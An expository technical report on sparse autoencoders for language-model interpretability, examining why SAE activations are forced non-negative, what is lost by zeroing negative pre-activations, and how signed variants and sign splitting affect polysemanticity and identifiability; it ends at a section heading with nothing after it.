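# Negative pre-activations in sparse autoencoders and their effect on polysemanticity

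## What does a sparse autoencoder do with a negative pre-activation?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that a person can name. SAEs are a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute. For each input, an SAE computes a signed score, called a pre-activation, for each of its hidden units. The standard design then sets every negative pre-activation to zero.

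A language model converts each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer. The values at a given point are the model's activations there. Researchers usually attach SAEs to the output of an attention layer, which moves information between tokens; to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own; or to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Inside the MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which distinguishes the coordinates from all other directions in the space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserve the word "neuron" for such coordinates.

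### Polysemanticity and superposition

Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning that they respond to a single concept, but many are polysemantic and respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, under 2%. Part of that shortfall may be due to GPT-4's limited skill at explaining, but there is little doubt that many neurons are polysemantic.

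The leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, but the directions are only nearly perpendicular, so when one feature is active, others seem faintly active too. This effect is called interference. If features are rare, they are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear function can filter out the small errors.

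Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in toy networks that compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and then recover it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The rectified linear unit, ReLU, is the function max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. As the features became sparser, the networks began to store extra ones, at first in antipodal pairs, where two features point in exactly opposite directions. For example, feature A might point up and feature B down in a single dimension. When A alone has the value 0.8, h is 0.8 and the two readings before the ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU replaces the false −0.8 with zero, so both features are recovered correctly. When A is 0.8 and B is 0.5 at once, h is 0.3 and both readings are wrong. The two features can therefore share a dimension as long as they rarely occur together. They don't need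 to be opposites in meaning, and the synthetic features in this experiment had no meaning at all.

Polysemanticity can also arise without superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review by Bereska and Gavves (2024), mentions features that are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neuron axes, and training noise that spreads one feature over several neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which neurons typically fired in isolation, and found that the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for context A, the model predicts the correct token with certainty there and splits its probability evenly among three tokens elsewhere, for an average cross-entropy loss (the penalty for giving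 the true next token a low probability) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, which makes it polysemantic, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7.

This convinced them that redesigning language models to have clean neurons would not work, so they turned to describing an existing model in other terms. SAEs train on squared error instead of cross-entropy. Under squared error, the polysemantic and monosemantic solutions may score the same, which would remove the example's incentive toward polysemanticity without creating one toward monosemanticity.

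### The standard encoder, decoder and loss

Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer language model and trained SAEs on them with between 512 and 131,072 hidden units, or latents. Each SAE approximates an activation vector as a constant plus a weighted sum of a few learned directions. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder, the decoder and the training loss are:

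f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

Here x is the activation vector and x̂ is its reconstruction. The encoder first subtracts the decoder bias b_dec, a constant vector, from x, and the decoder adds it back at the end. Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc belongs to one latent. The latent's pre-activation z is the dot product of that row with the centred input x − b_dec, plus the latent's entry in the encoder bias b_enc. It can be positive or negative, depending partly on the biases. Applying the ReLU gives f(x), the vector of latent activations, none of which is negative. Each column of W_dec is one latent's decoder direction, which the decoder scales by the latent's activation and adds to the reconstruction.

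The loss has two terms that conflict. The squared error is lower when the copy is more accurate. The L1 penalty is the sum of the activations' absolute values, multiplied by a coefficient λ that the experimenter chooses. It is lower when activations are small, so it pushes many of them to zero. The decoder directions must have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the directions to match. Even with this constraint, the penalty makes active latents systematically too small, because shrinking them slightly lowers the penalty by more than it raises the squared error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this effect shrinkage.

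The ReLU gives the encoder much the same form as an MLP layer in a language model, which Bricken and colleagues considered an advantage. Later encoders can set positive pre-activations to zero too. TopK keeps only the k largest pre-activations, and JumpReLU keeps only those above a positive threshold. In their usual form, both also set every negative pre-activation to zero.

### A worked example

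In this example, an SAE with four latents receives the two-dimensional activation x = (3, −1). Its decoder bias is b_dec = (1, 2), so the centred input is x − b_dec = (2, −3). For simplicity, each latent's decoder direction equals its encoder row.

| Latent | Encoder row and decoder direction | Encoder bias | Pre-activation | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | −3 | 0 |
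| 3 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.6, −0.8) | −3.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Latent 3, for instance, has a pre-activation of 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−3) + 0.19 = −0.01. The reconstruction is the sum of the two active latents' contributions and the decoder bias: 2 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, −0.8) + (1, 2) = (3.3, 1.6). The first coordinate is close to the true value of 3, but the second is far from the true value of −1, and the squared error is 6.85.

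Latent 2 had the largest score of the four in absolute size, and latent 3 was a hair's breadth from zero. After the ReLU they are indistinguishable. Had the SAE kept the −3 and subtracted three units of latent 2's direction, the reconstruction would have been (3.3, −1.4) and the squared error 0.25. Keeping the −0.01 would have changed almost nothing. (The numbers flatter the negative side, of course. A trained SAE that often met such inputs would probably have given some other latent the direction (0, −1).)

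The ReLU also prevents a latent from learning from an input that gives it a negative pre-activation. Training adjusts each weight by its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. By the chain rule, the gradient for a latent's encoder row is the product of three factors: the slope of the loss with respect to the latent's activation, the slope of the ReLU at the pre-activation, and the centred input. For latent 2, the squared error has a slope of 5.2, so an activation below zero would reduce the error. But the ReLU's slope is 0 for all negative numbers, so the product is 0. The same holds for latent 3, even though its pre-activation is only −0.01, and for both encoder biases. The gradients for the two latents' decoder directions are also 0, because they are proportional to the latents' activations, which are 0. The shared decoder bias does get a gradient and can shift both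 pre-activations a little, but only as a by-product of fitting the rest.

Each ReLU latent divides the activation space in two with a flat boundary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls the two sides the positive-score and nonpositive-score regions. The latent's output grows with distance from the boundary in the positive-score region and is zero throughout the nonpositive-score region, so the decoder cannot use that latent to distinguish between inputs in the nonpositive-score region.

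### Two things called "neuron"

Researchers introduced SAEs to address the polysemanticity of neurons in the model under study. Bricken and colleagues found evidence that SAEs helped a good deal. One member of the team rated the interpretability of randomly chosen neurons and latents on a 14-point scale, judging the latents at several levels of activation. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for latents.

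Latents are also hidden units of a network, however, and the literature uses the word "neuron" loosely. Bricken and colleagues write of "autoencoder neurons" and Zhang and colleagues of "SAE neurons". *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) calls them "latents", as this report does. Distinguishing latents from the model's neurons matters because both can be polysemantic, and most of what follows concerns polysemanticity in latents.

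One latent in Bricken and colleagues' 2023 work tracks Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is 98% at activations above 5 and 25% when the latent is barely active. Bricken and colleagues therefore doubted that their latents were completely monosemantic and suspected that the low activations contained some polysemanticity.

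Zhang and colleagues define a concept as a set of inputs, so a latent that fires on tigers and on cars has learned one concept by their definition and two by ours. Whether a latent is polysemantic then depends on human vocabulary. That seems right to a point, and it is a good reason to be careful about grading latents by whether a label comes to mind, but it doesn't make the tiger-and-car latent any easier to use.

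### How researchers score an SAE

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many inputs. Some authors also average over coordinates and some do not, and activations differ in size from model to model, so raw values seldom compare across papers. Gao and colleagues therefore divide by the error of a trivial guess, the mean activation vector μ. The coefficient of determination, R², carries the same information the other way up:

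R² = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖²

It equals 1 for a perfect copy, 0 for a copy no better than the mean, and less than 0 for anything worse.

L0 is the average number of latents with a nonzero activation per input. In the worked example, it is 2. A latent that could take negative values would count once whether its activation was positive or negative, which matters when comparing signed and unsigned SAEs at the same L0.

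The dead fraction is the share of latents that never activate, or almost never. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures, and that 7% were dead in an SAE of 16 million latents trained with them. Bricken and colleagues checked which latents did not fire over 12,500 training steps, which is about 100 million activation vectors at their batch size. Because the window varies between papers, a dead fraction means little unless the window is given. Dead latents tend to stay dead because a latent with a negative pre-activation on every input has no gradient of its own to make it active again.

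Loss recovered asks how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. Writing CE for the model's cross-entropy loss,

loss recovered = 1 − (CE with SAE − CE original) / (CE with zeros − CE original)

where "with zeros" means that the experimenter has replaced the activations with a vector of zeros. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, with 4,096 latents, recovered 79%, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. The measure flatters SAEs on the residual stream, because zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues scores 98.2% on GPT-4, yet GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute.

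None of these numbers measures polysemanticity. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct every input perfectly without revealing any structure.

### The discarded half

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, describe the non-negativity of standard SAEs as "discarding half of the representation space". In their own SAE, which keeps both signs, they show a latent that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give "pressure too high" and "pressure too low" as another axis that an ordinary SAE must split between two latents. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, cite Zhu and colleagues for the finding that trained dictionaries often contain both a direction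 and its approximate opposite.

If such cases are typical, the −3 in the worked example carried information. But superposition predicts many negative scores that carry none. When thousands of directions are only nearly perpendicular, any active feature produces small positive and negative scores on unrelated latents, and the −0.01 looks like one of those. Even a large negative score need not be related to the latent's concept, because in the antipodal pairs described by Elhage and colleagues, unrelated features point in opposite directions. So the question is whether the discarded negative scores contain useful information, and whether a latent that kept them would represent a concept and its opposite or two unrelated concepts.

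## Why are SAE activations required to be non-negative?

Researchers were representing data as sparse sums of learned directions long before SAEs, and the best-known early methods allowed both positive and negative coefficients. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a dictionary, a set of such directions, from small patches of natural photographs. Their training penalised large coefficients regardless of sign. A direction that looked like a bright bar could therefore have a positive coefficient in one patch and a negative coefficient in another, where it represented a dark bar. K-SVD, a dictionary-learning algorithm that Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published in 2006, limits how many directions can represent each example but allows coefficients of either sign.

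In 1999, Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung applied non-negative matrix factorization to photographs of faces. The method approximates a table of non-negative data by the product of two smaller tables, one of directions and one of coefficients, in which no entry is negative. The directions therefore can't cancel one another and have to add up to the data. Lee and Seung's directions looked like eyes, noses and mouths, whereas principal component analysis, which allows both signs, found distorted whole faces that partly cancel one another.

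SAEs for language models adopted only half of Lee and Seung's rule. Their activations cannot be negative, but their decoder directions can have negative entries, so one latent can cancel part of what another adds. For example, in the direction of the Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied, the three largest entries by absolute size are all negative, even though the data are outputs of the language model's ReLU and so are never negative. The constraint guarantees that each latent pushes the reconstruction in only one direction, but not that the latents are parts in Lee and Seung's sense.

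SAE researchers don't seem to have deliberately borrowed the rule from non-negative matrix factorization. Gao and colleagues don't mention it when they trace SAEs back through Olshausen and Field to Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang, who introduced sparse coding with more directions than dimensions in 1993. The rule probably came in with the ReLU, which was already a standard choice for the hidden layer of a neural network.

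### From sparse coding to an encoder

Zhu and colleagues derive the usual SAE encoders from classical sparse coding, and the derivation shows exactly where non-negativity enters. Suppose that the decoder is fixed. For an input x, sparse coding looks for the activations f that minimise

½‖x − (W_dec f + b_dec)‖² + λR(f)

where R is a penalty on activations that are not sparse. A common way to solve this is the proximal gradient method, which repeats two moves. It takes a step downhill on the squared error, arriving at some point z, and then applies the proximal operator of the penalty:

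prox(z) = the a that minimises ½‖a − z‖² + λR(a)

The operator looks for a point that is close to z but has a low penalty.

The gradient of the squared error with respect to f is W_decᵀ(W_dec f + b_dec − x). If the method starts from f = 0, the gradient is −W_decᵀ(x − b_dec), and a downhill step of size one leads to

z = W_decᵀ(x − b_dec)

Each entry of z is the dot product of one decoder direction with the centred input. This is a latent's pre-activation when the encoder row equals the decoder direction and the encoder bias is zero. Zhu and colleagues then replace W_decᵀ with a separately trained matrix and add a trained bias, which gives the SAE encoder with the proximal operator as its activation function.

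A single step gives only a crude solution. When many directions overlap, the usual guarantee that a step lowers the objective holds only for small steps. With 16 latents per dimension, as in Zhu and colleagues' SAEs, the step could be at most 1/16. They acknowledge that a single step is approximate and rely on the trained weights to compensate. The derivation therefore explains the form of the encoder but does not prove that a trained SAE finds the best sparse code.

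### The ReLU case in full

Let the penalty be the L1 norm, with the added rule that no activation may be negative. Each latent then has its own separate problem. Given its pre-activation z, choose the activation a ≥ 0 that minimises

½(a − z)² + λa

The slope of this cost is a − z + λ. If z is greater than λ, the slope is zero at a = z − λ, where the cost is lowest. If z is λ or less, the slope is positive for every a above zero, so the cost is lowest at a = 0. Both cases fit the formula a = max(z − λ, 0), which is a ReLU shifted by λ. An ordinary ReLU layer can compute this because a trained encoder bias can supply the shift.

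Without the constraint, the cost is ½(a − z)² + λ|a|. Nothing changes for positive a. For negative a, the penalty is −λa and the slope is a − z − λ, which is zero at a = z + λ. That point is negative only if z is below −λ. When z lies between −λ and λ, neither side has a minimum of its own and the best choice is zero. The solution is

a = sign(z) · max(|z| − λ, 0)

which signal-processing researchers call soft thresholding. It replaces small scores with zero and moves large ones toward zero by λ, on both sides.

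The difference is sharpest as λ shrinks to zero, when the constrained solution becomes the plain ReLU and the unconstrained solution becomes a = z. The ReLU still produces zeros, all of them due to the non-negativity constraint, while a = z produces none. A single bias cannot make the unconstrained solution sparse, because it shifts positive and negative scores in the same direction. Sparse signed latents therefore require an explicit threshold on each side of zero or some other limit.

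JumpReLU follows from an L0 penalty, which adds λ to the loss for each nonzero activation, whatever its size. Setting an activation to zero adds ½z² in squared error, while keeping it at its score z adds λ, so keeping it gives a lower loss when z² exceeds 2λ. The non-negativity constraint limits this to z above √(2λ), which is JumpReLU's threshold. Without the constraint, scores below −√(2λ) would also give nonzero activations.

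TopK replaces the sparsity penalty with a hard limit of k active latents. Without the non-negativity constraint, keeping a score z reduces the loss by ½z², so the best choice is to keep the k scores with the largest absolute values, which is the rule behind Zhu and colleagues' AbsTopK. With the constraint, keeping a negative score doesn't reduce the loss, so the best choice is to keep the k largest positive scores.

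The worked example in the previous section had pre-activations of 2, −3, −0.01 and 0.5. Each penalty treats them as follows.

| Penalty | With the constraint | Activations | Without the constraint | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 1 | ReLU shifted by 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | Soft threshold at ±1 | 1, −2, 0, 0 |
| L0, λ = 1 | JumpReLU, threshold 1.41 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | Hard threshold at ±1.41 | 2, −3, 0, 0 |
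| At most 2 active | TopK | 2, 0, 0, 0.5 | 2 largest absolute values | 2, −3, 0, 0 |

Each of the three penalties has the same value for a score and its negative, so the non-negativity constraint needs a justification other than sparsity.

### The redundant ReLU in TopK

Gao and colleagues apply a ReLU after TopK in their code to guarantee non-negative activations. They found that the training curves with and without it were indistinguishable, because the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive. Even if only a tenth of the pre-activations were positive in one of their SAEs with 32,768 latents, that would be more than 3,000, far more than the 128 that TopK keeps. Zhu and colleagues state that the ReLU has no effect whenever at least k pre-activations are zero or above.

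TopK ranks scores from highest to lowest, so strongly negative scores come last even without a ReLU. Removing the ReLU therefore doesn't turn a TopK SAE into a signed SAE. With k = 3 and no ReLU, the worked example would keep 2, 0.5 and −0.01 and discard −3. To keep strongly negative scores, a designer would have to rank by absolute value.

Newer SAE designs also keep activations non-negative. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes JumpReLU, introduced for SAEs in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), and BatchTopK as the state of the art. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that ranks pre-activations across a batch of inputs. After training, the paper converts its BatchTopK SAEs to JumpReLU SAEs with a single positive threshold for all latents. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes SAEs in general as having an activation function that enforces non-negativity, and it counts a latent as active only when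 its value is above zero.

### The reasons SAE authors give

The papers that established SAEs for language models say little about why activations should be non-negative. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) introduce the ReLU in a single sentence, citing a 1975 paper on neural networks but giving no argument. By contrast, they give three reasons for using the same weights in the encoder and decoder: this matches their expectation that one direction should both detect and define a feature, halves memory use, and removes any doubt about which direction to interpret.

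Gao and colleagues say that their extra ReLU guarantees non-negative activations, but they don't explain why activations should be non-negative. They kept this constraint when they tested whether a trained SAE's activations were the right size. They froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searched for the positive activation values that gave the best reconstruction. The search tended to raise the activations of ReLU SAEs, which is consistent with the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes, but not those of TopK SAEs. Because the search excluded negative values, it could not show whether any latent would have done better with one.

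Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE over older dictionary-learning methods because an SAE can train on billions of examples and because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the language model itself cannot access. Exact recovery of a sparse code is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, so the language model surely does not do it. An SAE encoder resembles an MLP layer and should have a similar ability to separate features.

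Bricken and colleagues' concern that an encoder could be "too strong" is the closest the three papers come to an argument for the ReLU, but it isn't a reason to prefer non-negative latents over signed ones. Two-sided soft thresholding equals ReLU(z − λ) − ReLU(−z − λ), so an MLP can compute it with two hidden units and a subtraction. A signed encoder of this form is therefore not "too strong" in their sense.

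Cunningham and colleagues considered whether one-sidedness distorted the results when they scored SAE latents against other sets of directions. For two of these baselines, random directions and the coordinates of the residual stream, they replaced negative activations with zero. They also raised the concern that the comparison might be unfair because an SAE latent can respond to less than a full direction in activation space, but they report that this does not explain the SAE's advantage. If they are right, one-sidedness alone does not make latents easier to interpret.

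### The case for the constraint

A better argument for the constraint is that many features may have no meaningful negative value. For example, Bricken and colleagues describe a latent that fires on DNA sequences, long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. An activation of zero means that the feature is absent, but it is hard to say what −5 would mean. If most features are like this, a signed latent doesn't need negative values to represent its feature, and training may use them for something unrelated.

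Experiments are also easier to interpret when a latent's zero means that its feature is absent. To test what a latent does, researchers often remove its contribution and watch how the language model's predictions change. Cunningham and colleagues lower the activation vector along the latent's direction only until the latent stops being active. With a non-negative latent, this removes the feature. If a latent is positive for "man" and negative for "woman", zero could mean that neither concept is present or that both are present and cancel, so the effect of setting it to zero is harder to interpret.

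Latents with only non-negative activations also need shorter explanations. In Cunningham and colleagues' automated scoring, GPT-4 describes a latent from five of the text fragments on which it is most active. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the latent's activations on ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The procedure rescales activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, with no values for negative activations. A signed latent would need one description for its positive activations and another for its negative ones, and a judge would have to decide whether the two belonged together. That extra work is a disadvantage of signed latents, although it partly reflects how researchers built the scoring.

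Elhage and colleagues' toy networks sometimes store two unrelated features as an antipodal pair, pointing in opposite directions. Two non-negative latents can describe these features separately, whereas a single signed latent would combine them. This gives some support for requiring non-negative activations, although the requirement may have drawbacks.

Zhu and colleagues dispute the premise that features are simply present or absent. They argue that the sign of the coefficient carries meaning for some concepts. In a sentence about a monarch, for example, the sign can determine whether the next word should be "king" or "queen". Both kinds of feature could easily exist in the same model. The argument from absence is convincing for DNA and Arabic script but much less so for gender or sentiment, so how strong it is overall depends on how common each kind of feature is.

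### How much of the negative side is interference?

In the simplest model of the stray scores that superposition produces, the latents' directions are random unit vectors. The residual stream of GPT-2 small, which SAE researchers often use, has 768 dimensions. The dot product of two random unit vectors in that space averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. A feature active with strength 10 therefore typically gives an unrelated latent a stray score of about 0.36 in magnitude. By symmetry, half of these stray scores are negative.

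The typical stray score grows with the square root of the number of active features, because their independent contributions partly cancel. With 32 features active at strength 10, each typically contributing about 0.36, the stray score is about √32 × 0.36, or 2. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a sum of many such contributions should be roughly normally distributed, so a real feature should stand out by having more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts.

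They tested a version of this idea by comparing latents' interpretability scores with the shape of their activation distributions. The scores correlated only weakly with skew (a measure of lopsidedness), at about 0.2, and with kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are), which they report as 0.24 in the text but 0.15 in the table. The SAE activations had also already passed through a ReLU, so the skew doesn't measure how the negative values were distributed.

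Stray scores are a problem when an SAE has many latents, even if most of the scores are small. With 32,768 latents and a single background feature of strength 10, about 90 unrelated latents would score above 1 by chance under the normal approximation, and about 90 more would score below −1. A real but weak feature with a score of 1 would rank behind about 90 false ones if the SAE compared only positive scores, and behind about 180 if it compared absolute values, since the large negative scores would then count too.

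This argument for the constraint is sound, but the effect is smaller than it appears from the doubling. The tails of a normal distribution fall off quickly, so a modest increase in the threshold removes the extra noise. In the example, a signed SAE with thresholds at about ±1.08 would let through as many stray scores as a one-sided SAE with a threshold at 1.

The ReLU also leaves positive interference in place. Gao and colleagues found evidence that removing small positive activations matters. They compared ReLU and TopK SAEs of the same size and similar L0, using an automated method that describes each latent by short patterns of tokens. Recall, the share of real activations that the descriptions predicted, was over 1.5 times as high for TopK as for ReLU, while precision, the share of predicted activations that were real, stayed above 0.9 times the ReLU figure. They take this as a sign that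 TopK has fewer spurious positive activations. A score's size seems to be a better indicator of noise than its sign.

Related latents in a trained SAE overlap far more than random directions do (0.036), which increases crosstalk, but training can also adjust the encoder to reduce it. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for different kinds of base64 text (data encoded as letters and digits) with similar decoder directions. Training had moved their encoder rows further apart than their decoder directions, which reduced the crosstalk between them. In a replication that Neel Nanda summarised in a comment on their paper, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder row and its decoder direction was only 0.5, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way. Nanda suggests that the encoder learns the direction that best detects a feature with little interference, while the decoder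 learns to approximate the feature's true direction. A trained encoder may therefore produce fewer stray scores, positive or negative, than the random model predicts.

The noise advantage of non-negative latents also disappears if they come in opposite pairs. When one latent has a stray score of −0.36, a latent with the opposite encoder row and the same bias of zero has a stray score of +0.36. An SAE with 65,536 non-negative latents in exact opposite pairs would therefore admit as much noise as one with 32,768 signed latents and the same threshold on each side. The constraint keeps noise out only where the SAE has no latent for the opposite direction. One-sided features such as DNA don't need that latent, so the SAE loses nothing by leaving it out. An SAE can represent both sides of a two-sided concept only by adding the second latent, which lets the noise back in.

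## What is lost when negative pre-activations are set to zero?

A single latent loses its whole negative side, but a dictionary of many latents may lose much less. Any number u satisfies

u = ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u)

because at least one of the two terms is always zero. Suppose that an SAE has a latent with decoder direction d and pre-activation u. If it also has a latent with direction −d and pre-activation −u, the two together contribute ReLU(u)·d + ReLU(−u)·(−d) = u·d, which is exactly what one signed latent would contribute. The second latent has the pre-activation −u if its encoder row and encoder bias are the negatives of the first latent's.

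In the worked example, a fifth latent with direction (0, −1) would have a pre-activation of 3 and correct the reconstruction exactly as a signed latent 2 would. L0 would also be the same, since only one latent of such a pair is active at a time.

The identity also applies to TopK. Suppose a TopK SAE has 2H latents in exact opposite pairs. Each pair has the scores u and −u, the larger of which is |u|. The k largest of the 2H scores are then the k largest absolute values among H signed scores, which are the ones AbsTopK keeps. A TopK SAE can therefore match any AbsTopK SAE if it is twice as wide. The non-negativity constraint requires more latents, but information is lost only when training fails to find the second latent of a pair.

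Wieciech and colleagues call the use of two latents for one axis sign splitting. Sign splitting makes the dictionary larger and harder to use. A researcher who finds a latent for "man" still has to find the latent for "woman" separately. Moving the language model along the whole axis then requires turning one latent down and the other up. The two latents also have separate encoder rows and biases, so nothing guarantees that one starts to fire where the other stops.

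### When the second latent is missing

Training a ReLU latent to represent one side of an axis does not create a latent for the other side. The latent gets no gradient from inputs that give it a negative pre-activation, so another latent has to activate on those inputs and learn to represent them. If latents are scarce, an SAE loses the least reconstruction accuracy by leaving out the rarer or weaker side of the axis.

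Wieciech and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 512 dimensions and 128 random axes. Each axis was active in 5% of examples. Active values were positive 70% of the time, and positive values were larger in magnitude on average. They trained Gated SAEs, a design by Rajamanoharan and colleagues in which one part of the encoder determines whether a latent is active and another determines how strongly. They then computed the factor, ideally 1, that best scaled the SAE's estimates of each axis's coefficient to the true values, with separate factors for positive and negative coefficients.

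With 128 non-negative latents, the average factor was 0.59 for positive values and −0.05 for negative ones, so the estimates carried almost no information about negative values. With 256 non-negative latents, the factors were 1.02 for positive values and 1.04 for negative ones. A signed version with 128 latents did about as well as the non-negative version with 256, and its reconstruction error was within 0.1% of that version's.

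The size of the error fits this account. Given the experiment's settings, negative values contribute about 0.0033 to the mean squared value of a coordinate. The narrow Gated SAE's squared error was about 0.0030 higher than the wide one's, so the narrow SAE lost nearly all of that contribution.

Doubling the width improved an ordinary ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty only from 0.0180 to 0.0173, while the wide Gated SAE reached 0.0100. Wieciech and colleagues attribute the ReLU SAEs' poor results to the constraint and shrinkage together. But with 256 latents for 128 axes, the constraint no longer prevents a full solution, so the remaining shortfall must come from the penalty or from training.

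This test is a worst case for the constraint, because every axis has two sides and the narrow SAE has exactly one latent per axis. Real SAEs have more latents per axis, and a smaller share of the axes have two sides.

### How much width does sign splitting cost?

Wieciech and colleagues work out the cost for a simple case. Let the data contain N features, of which a fraction p come in pairs with exactly opposite directions. A non-negative SAE needs one latent per feature, so its width is H = N. A signed SAE needs one latent for each of the (1 − p)N unpaired features and one for each of the pN/2 pairs. Its width is

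(1 − p)N + pN/2 = H(1 − p/2)

If every feature has an opposite, the width halves. If a tenth of them do, it falls by 5%.

Their signed latents also need more parameters. In their SAEs the encoder reuses the decoder directions, so a non-negative latent has d numbers for its direction, where d is now the dimension of the activations, and a small number c of other parameters. A signed latent has three more: two thresholds, one on each side of zero, and a second scale for negative activations. The signed SAE is smaller overall if

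H(1 − p/2)(d + c + 3) < H(d + c)

Dividing by H and expanding the left side gives

(d + c + 3) − (p/2)(d + c + 3) < d + c

which simplifies to 3 < (p/2)(d + c + 3), or

p > 6/(d + c + 3)

The last line of the derivation in their appendix has 2 instead of 6, but the line above it and their main text both lead to 6. Ignoring c, the break-even point for d = 2,048, the dimension in both of their language models, is 6/2,051, or about 0.29%.

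In an SAE with 32,768 latents, three extra parameters per latent add 98,304 parameters. Removing 48 latents with 2,051 parameters each saves 98,448, so 48 opposed pairs among 32,768 features are enough to offset the parameters added by the signed design. Wieciech and colleagues recommend a simpler version with only one extra parameter per latent, which breaks even when about 0.10% of features belong to opposed pairs. AbsTopK adds no parameters, so any opposed pair saves parameters.

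However, a low break-even point is a weak argument for signed latents. At p = 1%, well above the break-even point, the signed SAE would have only 0.35% fewer parameters. Halving the width without losing any features requires p = 1, unless unrelated features share latents, which is a different kind of saving and makes those latents polysemantic. Because unrelated features can share a latent, the fraction of signed latents that fire on both sides can't be used as a measure of p, as Wieciech and colleagues acknowledge.

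The calculation also assumes that width limits the SAE. An SAE with many dead latents has enough unused ones to represent opposite directions separately, and the difficulty is training them to learn any feature at all. Sign splitting is a problem when all the latents are in use, because a second latent for gender then takes the place of one that could have represented a rare feature.

### Opposed directions and unique codes

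Nelson and colleagues raise a different problem. They want SAEs to be identifiable, meaning that two training runs on the same data should give nearly the same directions and activations, apart from the order and sign of the latents. Older research on sparse coding gives conditions that guarantee a unique sparse code, and opposed directions violate them.

One such condition is the restricted isometry property. It requires that, for every code z with at most a given number of nonzero entries,

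(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖W_dec z‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some small δ. In words, decoding a sparse code roughly preserves its length. To see why this makes codes unique, suppose that two codes z and z′, each with at most k nonzero entries, decode to the same vector. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and decodes to zero. If the property holds for 2k entries with δ below 1, only a difference of length zero can do that, so z and z′ are the same code.

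If the dictionary contains both d and −d, and both activations are 1, the code has a squared length of 2 but decodes to d − d = 0. The inequality then holds only if δ is at least 1, so the guarantee no longer applies. Another common condition limits the dictionary's coherence, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. A dictionary with an opposed pair has a coherence of 1, the highest possible value.

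The problem remains for a pair such as "man" and "woman", even though the two latents rarely fire together. Nelson and colleagues relax the condition to cover only combinations that occur in the data, but their version pools the active latents of two independently drawn inputs. If one latent fires on the first input and its opposite fires on the second, the pooled set contains both, and the condition fails.

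That doesn't prove that the codes of a non-negative SAE are ambiguous, because the classical conditions are for codes with signs. If signs are allowed, the vector 3d has two codes with one active latent: 3 on the first latent or −3 on the second. If activations cannot be negative, only the first is possible, and any alternative, such as 8 on the first and 5 on the second, needs two active latents. The non-negativity constraint thus removes the ambiguity that an opposed pair would otherwise create. However, the SAE loses the use of existing proofs. Nelson and colleagues say only that opposed pairs make the applicability of the theory "unclear at best". Experiments are needed to determine whether signed SAEs are more stable in practice.

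### Do features really have two sides?

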